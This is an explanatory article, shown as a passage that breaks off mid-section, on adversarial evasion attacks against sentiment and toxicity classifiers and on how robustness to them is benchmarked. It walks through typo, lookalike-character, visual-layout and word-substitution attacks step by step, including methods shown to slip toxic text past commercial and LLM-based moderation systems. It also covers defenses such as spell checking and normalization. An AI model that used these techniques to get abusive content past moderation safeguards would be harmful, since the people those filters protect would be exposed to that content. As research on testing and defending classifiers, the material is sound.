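# Adversarial attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and how robustness to them is benchmarked

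## Text classifiers and what counts as an attack on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". An adversarial attack edits the text so that the classifier's label changes but a human reader's would not. One mistyped letter is sometimes enough. Researchers have written software that finds such edits automatically, and they have gathered the results into benchmarks that measure robustness, meaning how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps when someone deliberately edits its input. Sentiment analysis and toxicity detection recur throughout this work.

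### From text to label

Most of the classifiers in these benchmarks are neural networks. The network first converts each word or word fragment into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its layers then combine the vectors into one raw score per label. A final step called the softmax turns the raw scores z₁, …, zₖ into confidence scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

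The classifier predicts the label with the highest confidence score. If a two-label classifier gives a sentence 63.7% for "negative" and 36.3% for "positive", an edit that shifts about 14 points from "negative" to "positive" flips the label.

Sentiment analysis classifies text by the attitude it expresses, which in the simplest version is either positive or negative. Apps use it on customer reviews to produce recommendation scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, suggest that an attacker could alter real reviews to discredit a competitor or promote poor products. This motive is a little weak, since anyone who can post a review can write a favorable one.

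Toxicity detection, also called abuse detection, gives people a more convincing reason to attack. The classifier labels comments toxic or non-toxic so that a platform can hide the toxic ones or send them to a moderator. Someone who writes abuse wants to get the comment past the classifier while keeping the insult clear to its target. In *TCAB*, a benchmark of 1.5 million automatically generated attacks, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) also consider the opposite aim. A user could trick someone else into posting text that triggers the filter, to get that person banned. The researchers expect this to be much rarer, and they attack only toxic comments in their toxicity datasets.

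Researchers also use toxicity classifiers to measure how toxic text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, including in the evaluation of language models. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

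### A definition

Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for the label that people give to x. The attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = y, and looks for an edited text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), while people still give x′ the label y.

The classifier f is the victim model, and x′ is an adversarial example. The requirement that f(x) = y excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong. An attacker has no need to change those texts, and in a two-label task, flipping the prediction would correct the mistake.

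Papers differ on how strictly they require that people would still give the altered text its original label. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, state that the true label of x′ is still y. Asthana and colleagues require only that f(x′) differ from f(x), and add that the changes should "ideally" be small enough for a person to label both texts the same way. The looser definition is closer to what attack software does. A program can check whether the classifier's label changed by running f again on x′, but it cannot determine how people would label x′, so it relies on automatic substitutes such as similarity scores.

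The attacker in this definition does not alter the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an evasion attack. An example is rewording an email to get it past a finished spam filter. NIST distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training data or the model's parameters before the model is used, for instance by slipping mislabelled emails into the filter's training set. Backdoor attacks combine the two, with the attacker planting a pattern during training and later putting the same pattern into an input. TCAB contains only evasion attacks.

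### Why "imperceptible" fits images better than text

Much of the vocabulary of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The size of the change is easy to measure, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ distance) or the number of pixels changed (the L₀ distance). Researchers can then set a threshold and treat any image changed by less than that as looking the same to a human.

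Text is made of separate symbols, so a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable. Distances borrowed from images do not help much. If L₀ counts changed words, then replacing "great" with "superb" and replacing "great" with "awful" both score 1. Wang and colleagues raise this problem in more general terms. Special characters come closest to an exception. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*, the list of attacks built into a popular toolkit, includes one that inserts invisible Unicode characters, so the text looks unchanged on the screen.

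Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of rule that an edited text might have to obey, instead of requiring the edits to be imperceptible. They illustrate each rule by breaking it in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a rule about meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks a rule about grammar. Writing "5umm3r's", along with other garbled letters, breaks a limit on how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks a rule against making a reader suspect tampering.

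Which rules matter depends on the attacker's situation. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, whereas someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the edits, because the readers are cooperating. Preserving the meaning also differs from preserving the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. In sentiment classification, it is usually the meaning that changes while the label stays the same. For example, "the acting is wooden" and "the acting is amateurish" mean different things, but both are negative. For sentiment, preserving the label is therefore usually a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning, and the definition of an attack uses the label requirement.

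### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, split attacks on language models into four interchangeable parts:

- The goal function checks the classifier's output and decides whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted goal accepts any wrong label; a targeted goal demands a particular one. With only two labels there is no difference.
- The transformation produces candidate edits, for example every synonym of a word, or every version of it with one letter missing.
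- The constraints accept or reject each candidate. One constraint might cap the number of changed words, another might set a minimum similarity between the edited text and the original.
- The search method decides which of the permitted candidates to try on the victim, in what order, and which to build on.

The parts work in a loop. The search method requests transformations of the current text, the constraints discard the invalid ones, the victim model scores some or all of the rest, and the goal function checks whether any of them has flipped the label. If none has, the search continues from a promising candidate until it succeeds or runs out of options. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey built on the same scheme, treats each attack as a constrained search problem. Attacks need a search method because there are too many candidates to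 test them all. A 20-word sentence with ten permitted substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or roughly 670 billion billion.

Separating an attack's parts can also show why one attack beats another. TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, had a higher published success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues reran the two search methods under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm was more successful. TextFooler's advantage had come from looser rules about which substitutes to allow. For this reason, TextAttack's developers now advise against comparing attacks in their published form.

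### What the attacker can observe

Search methods also depend on how much of the victim the attacker can see. With gradient access, the attacker can use the model's internals to compute how strongly each part of the input pushes the prediction towards one label or the other, which shows which words are worth changing. With score access, the attacker sees only the confidence scores but can still work gradually, keeping an edit that lowers "negative" from 64% to 57% and then looking for another. With label-only access, the same edit would appear to have no effect, because the output is "negative" before and after. Zeng and colleagues add a fourth category, blind attacks, which don't use the victim at all during the search.

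Many papers use the terms white box, gray box and black box, but not consistently. NIST counts both score-based and label-only attacks as black box. Asthana and colleagues call the typo attack DeepWordBug gray box and TextFooler black box, although Zeng and colleagues list both as needing confidence scores.

An attacker who cannot see a model's internals learns about it by sending queries, each of which requests one prediction. When Zeng and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier, the attacks that relied only on its scores averaged between 22 and 242 queries per text. Researchers usually limit the number of queries an attack can make. This limit is called the query budget, and for TCAB it was 500 per text.

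### One sentence, three attacks

Asthana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a movie review, "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier labels negative with 63.7% confidence. Three attacks change the label to positive. The table combines these results with Morris and colleagues' breakdown of each attack. Every attack in the table aims to make the classifier give any wrong label.

| Attack | Edited text | New prediction | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
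|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | the acting is amateirish | Positive, 82.1% | Common typing errors | Minimum word length; maximum number of changed words | Greedy |
| DeepWordBug | the acting is aateurish | Positive, 91.2% | Inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing letters | Maximum edit distance | Greedy, most influential words first |
| IGA | the acting is enthusiastic | Positive, 62.3% | Replacing a word with one that has a similar vector | Share of words changed; distance between word vectors | Genetic algorithm |

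A greedy search takes the best edit available at each step. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts, and recombines and alters the most promising ones.

Both typos fully meet the definition of an attack. Pruthi, named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, replaces "u" with "i", its neighbour on the keyboard, and DeepWordBug drops an "m". A person would still understand either version as a complaint about the acting. The classifier is more confident in its wrong answer than it was in the right one.

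IGA (improved genetic algorithm) swaps in "enthusiastic", which makes the review favourable, so the classifier is right to call it positive. The attack still worked as designed. It flipped the label, and the substitute passed the vector-distance check, perhaps because amateurs and enthusiasts are mentioned in similar sentences. TCAB records all three edits as successes, and human raters found that only about half of its edited sentiment texts kept their original label.

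### Two ways to count

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts. The victim classifies 920 of them correctly, and the attack flips 690 of those.

Attack success rate = flipped texts / texts correct before the attack = 690 / 920 = 75%

Accuracy under attack = texts still correct / all texts = (920 − 690) / 1,000 = 23%

The 80 texts that the victim got wrong from the start are missing from the first calculation and count as errors in the second. The two figures are linked by the accuracy on clean text, meaning text that nobody has edited:

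accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23. Because the formula includes clean accuracy, the two measures can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. If another victim classifies 800 of the same texts correctly and the attack flips 576 of them, it looks more robust than the first by success rate, which is lower at 72%, but less robust by accuracy under attack, which is also lower at 22.4%.

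Results vary widely with the choice of attack. Morris and colleagues trained a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, on 3,000 movie-review examples and measured a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Accuracy fell to 59.0% under the Pruthi attack, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler. By the formula above, the success rates against this same classifier were about 24%, 70% and 97%. Neither measure accounts for whether an edit preserves the label, so an edit like "enthusiastic" raises the success rate as much as a typo does.

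### From spam filters to toolkits

Attacks on text classifiers are older than the neural networks that now dominate the subject. NIST dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, in work by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. Lowd and Meek's "good word" attack, described in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), adds words common in ordinary mail to a spam message until they outweigh the suspicious ones. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, rejects the widespread belief that research on adversarial machine learning began in 2014. Wang and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues with first showing, in 2016, that added noise could make neural text classifiers fail. Many new methods followed around 2018, including HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Each came with its own code, and often its own test sample and victim model, so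 the published success rates were hard to compare. In 2020, two open-source toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, brought the methods under common interfaces.

TextAttack launched with 16 attacks assembled from shared parts. OpenAttack launched with 15, many of them the same, and has a looser design. Zeng and colleagues argue that TextAttack's four-part scheme does not naturally suit attacks that rewrite whole sentences, and OpenAttack includes three of those. OpenAttack also handles Chinese and can run several attacks in parallel, which helps because one of the slower methods takes over 100 seconds per text. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes the two toolkits as complementary, and Asthana and colleagues used both to build TCAB. An attack's name does not always identify a single program. TCAB includes two versions of TextBugger, one from TextAttack that only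 queries the victim and one from OpenAttack that has full access to it.

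## Attacks that change characters

People can still read "aateurish" as "amateurish" because most of the word is there. But the typo can make the word unrecognizable to a classifier, which looks up words or pieces of words in a fixed list.

### What a typo does to the input

Tokenization splits a text into the units on that list, known as tokens. Some classifiers use whole words as tokens and give every word missing from the list the same "unknown" vector. Almost any typo produces an unknown word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, whereas a classifier's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words.

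BERT, a pretrained network that developers adapt to tasks such as sentiment analysis, splits unlisted words into smaller pieces instead. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "nature" mistyped as "natuee". The tokenizer handles it as follows:

1. It looks for "natuee", doesn't find it, and drops letters from the end until it reaches a listed piece, "nat".
2. It does the same with the remaining "uee" and finds "##ue". The ## marks a piece that continues a word.
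3. The last letter becomes "##e".

The network now receives vectors for "nat", "##ue" and "##e" instead of the one it learned for "nature". Some pieces are also rare in the training data, so the network has learned little about them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and the rare piece "sembly".

The damage a typo does depends heavily on which word it hits, so an attacker gains a lot by finding the right word first. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a BERT sentiment classifier scored 92.9% on clean text. One typo per sentence lowered this to 91.7% when it hit the least informative word, 86.1% for a random word, and 69.0% for the most informative word.

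### DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues built DeepWordBug for an attacker with score access. It scores every word by its effect on the prediction and then misspells the top ones. The simplest score replaces a word with the unknown token and measures how far the confidence falls:

score(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

F is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" is positive. If its confidence falls to 60% without "favorite" and to 94% without "is", then "favorite" scores 35 and "is" scores 1.

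Other scores use fragments of the sentence. The head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". A combined score adds the two, with a weight on the tail. The attack then runs like this:

1. Score every word, which takes a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.
2. Sort the words from highest score to lowest.
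3. Make one edit to the top word. With "computer", the attack might swap two letters ("comptuer"), replace one ("computnr"), delete one ("compter") or insert one ("comnputer").
4. Add the cost of the edit to a running total. The cost is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. A swap costs 2 and the other edits cost 1.
5. Go on to the next word until the total reaches a cap.

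The published algorithm doesn't check the classifier's label between edits, so it keeps editing until it reaches its limit, even if the first typo has already changed the label. TextAttack's version stops as soon as the label changes.

With edit distance capped at 30, DeepWordBug cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive and negative Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. Misspelling randomly chosen words under the same cap left accuracy at 93.9%, so nearly all of the drop comes from how DeepWordBug ranks words to choose its targets. The kind of typo hardly matters against a classifier that uses whole words, because almost any typo turns a word into the same unknown token. Networks that read one character at a time are also vulnerable. Across eight datasets, the best method of scoring words reduced such a network's accuracy by an average of 48%, compared with 68% for the LSTM.

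A cap of 30 is high, though. The Amazon reviews average 83 words, so the attack can misspell more than a third of the words in a typical review, which any reader would notice. Gao and colleagues instead cite their spam dataset, where emails average 190 words and the share is 16%. They add that even a cap of 5 produces many successful attacks.

### TextBugger

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, keep the idea of ranking words but give the attack more to choose from. For each important word, TextBugger prepares five candidates:

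- the word with a space inside it
- the word with a letter missing
- the word with two letters swapped
- the word with a letter replaced by a lookalike or a neighbouring key
- a different word with a similar vector

TextBugger tries five kinds of edit on a word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, whereas DeepWordBug picks its typo without testing alternatives. If TextBugger has access to the classifier's gradients, it uses them to rank the words. If it has access only to the scores, it first finds the sentences that contribute most to the prediction and then ranks the words inside them.

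TextBugger also replaces the cap on edit distance with a check on meaning. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the original and the edited text into vectors p and q. The attack computes their cosine similarity,

S = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

and gives up on the text if S drops to 0.8 or below. Against three toxicity classifiers that Li and colleagues trained themselves, the version with gradient access succeeded on 82.5% to 94.8% of texts while changing about a tenth of the words.

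The edits did little to confuse people. Crowdworkers gave 94.9% of the attacked texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unedited ones. They spotted 30% of the planted errors and 38% of the errors already in the texts. Online comments often contain typos, so a few more don't necessarily look deliberate.

### HotFlip

TextBugger and DeepWordBug have to query the victim to measure the effect of an edit. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the victim's gradients to estimate the effect of every possible letter replacement at once. Its victim processes text character by character, with each character encoded as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the alphabet with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else.

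Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Changing letter j of word i from a to b turns the 1 for a into a 0 and the 0 for b into a 1. To a first-order approximation, the loss then changes by

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

and HotFlip picks the position and the new letter that make this largest. One forward and one backward pass through the network supply all the derivatives. Testing each flip separately on a text of 200 letters would take 200 × 25 = 5,000 queries.

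The formula approximates the loss with a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole letter isn't a small change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradients after each flip. It also uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits (ten in the experiments) instead of just one.

In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's label for a news story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. HotFlip made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the vectors that the network computes for misspelled words. The vector for "loral", a typo for "local", was closest to those for "moral" and "coral".

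These results are for news-topic classifiers and an attacker with access to the model's internals. TextAttack's HotFlip reproduces only a variant that replaces whole words, so the name can be misleading. Under strict rules about meaning and grammar, that variant found adversarial examples for only 2% of the sentiment sentences that the victim model had classified correctly.

### Pruthi's misspellings

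*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes an attack that skips the ranking step and tries every permitted typo until one flips the label. The rules come from research on reading, which suggests that people can follow text with jumbled letters as long as the first and last letters of each word stay in place. The attack may swap, drop or insert letters inside a word, or replace one with an adjacent letter on the keyboard. It does not change words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "the". If no single typo works, it keeps the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most and searches for a second.

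One typo cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. The reviews were still readable. In a small check, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

An LSTM that used whole words withstood the attack better than BERT, which uses word pieces, even though word pieces preserve part of a misspelled word. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, which is an attack success rate of 26%, against 49% for BERT. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of distinct inputs that an attacker can create. Nearly every typo in "beautiful" gives a whole-word classifier the same unknown token, so trying more typos in that word rarely helps the attacker. With word pieces, each typo is a new input. There are about 200 ways to insert a letter inside "beautiful" and only six ways to swap two neighbouring inner letters,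 which fits the finding that insertions did more damage than swaps.

*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of language-model tokenizers, found that typos tended to do more harm with tokenizers that keep words whole than with those that use smaller pieces. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but I think the two are compatible because one concerns random typos and the other concerns typos chosen by an attacker. A random typo does more harm when it breaks up a familiar whole word, but an attacker who can try hundreds of typos benefits from variety.

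### Letters that look alike

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduces VIPER, an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking characters, such as "ĉ" for "c". VIPER replaces each character in the text with a fixed probability p. It is a blind attack because it never queries the victim. The lookalikes come from comparing the characters' pixels, from the official descriptions of Unicode characters, or from a short handmade list of accented letters.

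Six people tried to type out the original sentences from versions altered by VIPER. They recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, even when VIPER replaced each character with 80% probability. With the accents-only list, they did about as well as on clean text.

At p = 0.1, VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. This isn't comparable with the success rates above, because Eger and colleagues counted any fall in the score as a success, even if the label didn't change. VIPER wastes most of its edits on harmless words. In 55% of the successful cases, it had happened to change one of 20 offensive words on a list the researchers drew up. Raising p makes the attack stronger but the text harder to read, which is why *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) tested VIPER at both 0.1 and 0.4.

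Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, extend the visual approach beyond single letters. Their attack places a short harmful message inside harmless text and uses layout and emphasis to make it stand out to a reader. They ran user studies with 370 people to narrow 108 visual designs to the 10 that readers recognized most reliably. The attack tries up to three of these designs on a moderation system and needs only the system's "safe" or "unsafe" output.

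Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 13 moderation systems, including commercial services and language models that screen content, and published one-attempt results for ten of them. Depending on the system and the type of harm, these ten caught between 45% and 100% of the toxic sentences before the attack and between 0% and 17% after it, while 92% of readers recognized the harmful message. Four open toxicity classifiers from the BERT family fell from 60–69% to 15–20%.

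The 92% is probably high for ordinary browsing, since the participants knew they were looking for harmful content. The visual design explains only part of the effect. Mixing the message into harmless text without any visual cues evaded one commercial service about 70% of the time, much as adding "good words" once helped spam get past filters.

The same study ran DeepWordBug and TextBugger for comparison, and both did poorly. DeepWordBug's evasion rate ranged from 5% to 62% across the 13 systems, but this includes toxic texts that a system would have missed anyway. GPT-4o, for example, missed between 0% and 11% of the unedited sentences, depending on the type of harm, and 9% of those that DeepWordBug edited. For all ten systems with published figures, DeepWordBug's evasion rate lies within that system's range of miss rates on unedited text. Letter edits may therefore add very little against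 current moderation systems. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) likewise found that larger language models are less affected by typos, although they are still sensitive to them.

### Undoing the edits

Character attacks usually keep the meaning because readers can work out the original word. Software often can too. Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The network receives each word's first letter, its last letter, and the inner letters without their order, so swapping inner letters has no effect on it. The table gives the accuracy of their BERT sentiment classifier with several kinds of repair.

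| Repair before classification | Clean text | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Off-the-shelf spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition; a larger model handles unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition; unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last method gets 10.6 words per hundred wrong, against 6.9 for the one above it, yet it protects the classifier slightly better because turning every unknown word into "a" leaves the attacker with fewer distinct inputs to try. It lowers accuracy on clean reviews by two points. On a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy by five points because it also overwrote correctly spelled names. The spell checker even lowered the whole-word LSTM's accuracy under one typo, from 58.6% to 55.8%.

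Li and colleagues ran a commercial spell checker on texts that TextBugger had produced. The attack's success rate fell from 70–100% to 21–32% against five sentiment systems classifying long movie reviews, and from 58–82% to 15–43% against five toxicity systems. The spell checker fixed fewer than a tenth of the word replacements, so an attacker who expects spelling correction can use more of them.

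Normalization defends against lookalike characters by mapping each unusual character to the ordinary letter it most resembles. Eger and colleagues found that this almost completely undid the accents-only version of VIPER but worked less well against more varied lookalikes. It also slightly hurt performance on clean text, because English text contains some foreign names and words that are correctly spelled with accents. Normalization is less effective against the attack by Yang and colleagues, because capital letters alone can still make the message stand out after a platform strips out colour and formatting. About 80% of readers recognized the message in that form.

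## Attacks that replace words

A spell checker can often undo a typo, but it doesn't catch a replaced word, because the substitute is spelled correctly. The attacker's harder problem is preserving meaning, since a different word may change it and sometimes the sentence's correct label as well.

Replacing words with random synonyms rarely fools a classifier. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that for about 91% of the texts it tested, a random permitted rewording had a probability above 0.9 of leaving the label unchanged. Almost every text has close rewordings that change the label, but they are a very small share of the possibilities. An attack therefore needs a source of good substitutes and an efficient way to search through them.

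### TextFooler, step by step

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, which many later attacks copy in part or use as their point of comparison. It needs score access. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is dull and the ending is contrived" negative with 92% confidence (the scores in this example are made up). TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence falls:

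I(wᵢ) = F(X) − F(X without wᵢ)

X is the review, wᵢ is one of its words and F is the confidence in the original label.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 64% | 28 |
| dull | 71% | 21 |
| ending | 89% | 3 |
| film | 91% | 1 |

If deleting a word flips the label on its own, the formula also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. With two labels this doubles the word's score, since one label gains whatever the other loses. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" and "is" from the ranking and starts at the top, with "contrived":

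1. It fetches up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to that of "contrived". Say these include "engineered", "artificial", "forged" and "contrivance".
2. It discards words that are a different part of speech. "Contrivance" is a noun, so it goes.
3. It puts each remaining word into the review and compares the meaning before and after, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Suppose "forged" falls below the threshold.
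4. It queries the victim with the versions that are left. "Artificial" lowers the confidence to 75% and "engineered" to 58%. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "engineered", which did more damage, and moves on to "dull".
5. For "dull", suppose "boring" gives 60%, "bland" 46% and "drab" 41%. The last two both flip the label. TextFooler now picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, say "bland", and stops.

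The result is "The film is bland and the ending is engineered". The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the substitutes.

Step 1 depends heavily on the word vectors. Ordinary vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" are neighbors. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. But a word still has the same vector in every sentence, regardless of context. In one failure, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows someone the ransom money.

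The sentence-level check in step 3 catches some of these mistakes. In "melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was used and with "mise" when it was not. Removing the check also made the attack stronger, lowering a BERT classifier's accuracy on short movie reviews to 6.2%, compared with 11.5% with the check. The published description compares each candidate with the original text, but the pseudocode compares it with the text as edited so far, so several small shifts in meaning could add up without any one of them failing the check.

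The 2019 results on sentiment datasets looked like this:

| Victim | Reviews (average length) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | MR (20 words) | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| LSTM | IMDB (215 words) | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT | MR (20 words) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| BERT | IMDB (215 words) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
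| BERT | Yelp (152 words) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |

MR and IMDB contain movie reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. BERT was the state of the art at the time, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Later experiments showed that the figures also depended heavily on loose limits on what counted as a synonym.

The ranking step mattered a lot under these conditions. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

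### Where the substitutes come from

Taking replacement words from a dictionary is the most conservative approach. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack from 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. WordNet gives few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns, which often leaves the attack with few replacements to try.

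*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) finds substitute words using HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. In a review sentence about someone breaking "the pie dish", WordNet had no substitute for "pie". A method based on word vectors found six, including "tart" but also "shoemaker". The HowNet method found more than 60, among them "cake", "ham" and "popcorn".

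Words with the same sememes, such as "ham" and "pie", can have quite different meanings. Swapping them often leaves the sentiment of a review unchanged, because naming a different food doesn't make the review more positive or negative. Allowing these swaps helps the attacker by providing more substitutes to choose from. On short movie-review sentences, HowNet supplied an average of 11 substitutes per word, compared with three from WordNet. With the same search method, switching from WordNet to HowNet raised the success rate against BERT from 80.9% to 91.2%.

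An attacker who uses word vectors can get more substitutes by accepting words whose vectors are farther from the original word's, but these substitutes tend to be worse. Zang and colleagues tried this with an older attack and raised its success rate against BERT from 66.2% to 83.5%. The share of attacked texts that human raters judged to have kept their original sentiment fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

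The replacements from these sources don't depend on the surrounding sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an attack that uses a synonym list may replace "poor" with "broke", which matches the wrong sense of the word. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead uses a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. BERT is trained to do this before developers adapt it to classification. BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, then masks the top-ranked word and uses BERT to predict the 50 words most likely to fill the gap.

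BERT's suggestions usually fit the grammar, but they can reverse the meaning. If BAE hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad", because both words are natural there and the original is hidden. This mistake is especially serious in sentiment analysis, where a classifier that changes its label from positive to negative has labelled the edited text correctly.

BAE tries to remove such words by requiring the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. Antonyms always meet the part-of-speech requirement and sometimes meet the similarity requirement too. In one published example, BAE replaced "sorrow" with "humor" in a movie review's list of the emotions on the screen.

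*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the same month as BAE but gives BERT the complete sentence, with no words masked, and takes its most likely predictions at each position. In the sentence "I like the cat", "dog" is just as good a guess when "cat" is masked, but when "cat" is visible the predictions stay closer to its meaning. This method also produces candidates for every word in one pass through BERT, whereas masking requires a new pass for each word. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms, though Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some still get through.

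On long movie reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6%. BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words and used 454 queries, compared with 6.1% and 1,134 for TextFooler. It took 16 seconds per review, and TextFooler took 42.

On short movie reviews, BAE is weaker than TextFooler when it only replaces words. It left BERT with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because BAE takes its replacements from BERT's own predictions, which don't disturb a classifier built from BERT very much. When BAE could also insert words, accuracy fell to 19.2%. One insertion attack turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative.

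Readers found BAE's texts more natural than TextFooler's. In tests on three datasets, they recognized the original sentiment in 84–85% of the texts in which BAE had only replaced words, compared with 79–83% for TextFooler and 90–96% for unedited texts. When BAE's edits included insertions, readers recognized it in 79–84%, even though those texts had higher sentence-encoder similarity to the originals. An attack that relies on the encoder to preserve meaning can therefore change the meaning more while its similarity scores improve.

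*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) provides the best evidence about masked language models as a source of substitutes, because it compares two versions of an attack that differ only in that source. The attack, A2T, was designed to produce training examples quickly. Its standard version takes substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, and a variant takes them from BERT's predictions. Against a BERT classifier on short movie reviews, the standard version succeeded 20.9% of the time and the variant 37.7%.

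The variant looks much stronger, but Yoo and Qi suspect that many of its successes are false. They also attacked RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that classifies clean text more accurately. The standard attack succeeded less often against RoBERTa (18.6%) than against BERT, but the variant succeeded more often (40.9%). This makes sense if the variant often changes the true sentiment. The better classifier then gives the new, correct label, which counts as a successful attack, while a weaker classifier that keeps the old label looks robust.

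### Ranking the words

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack use greedy search with word importance ranking. They rank the words at the start, then go through them once in that order without revising earlier edits. If a text has W words and each has up to T substitutes, the number of queries grows roughly with W × T. Later attacks mostly differ in how they rank the words.

A2T ranks words by gradient. With eᵢ as the vector of word wᵢ and L as the loss, its importance score is

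I(wᵢ) = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖₁

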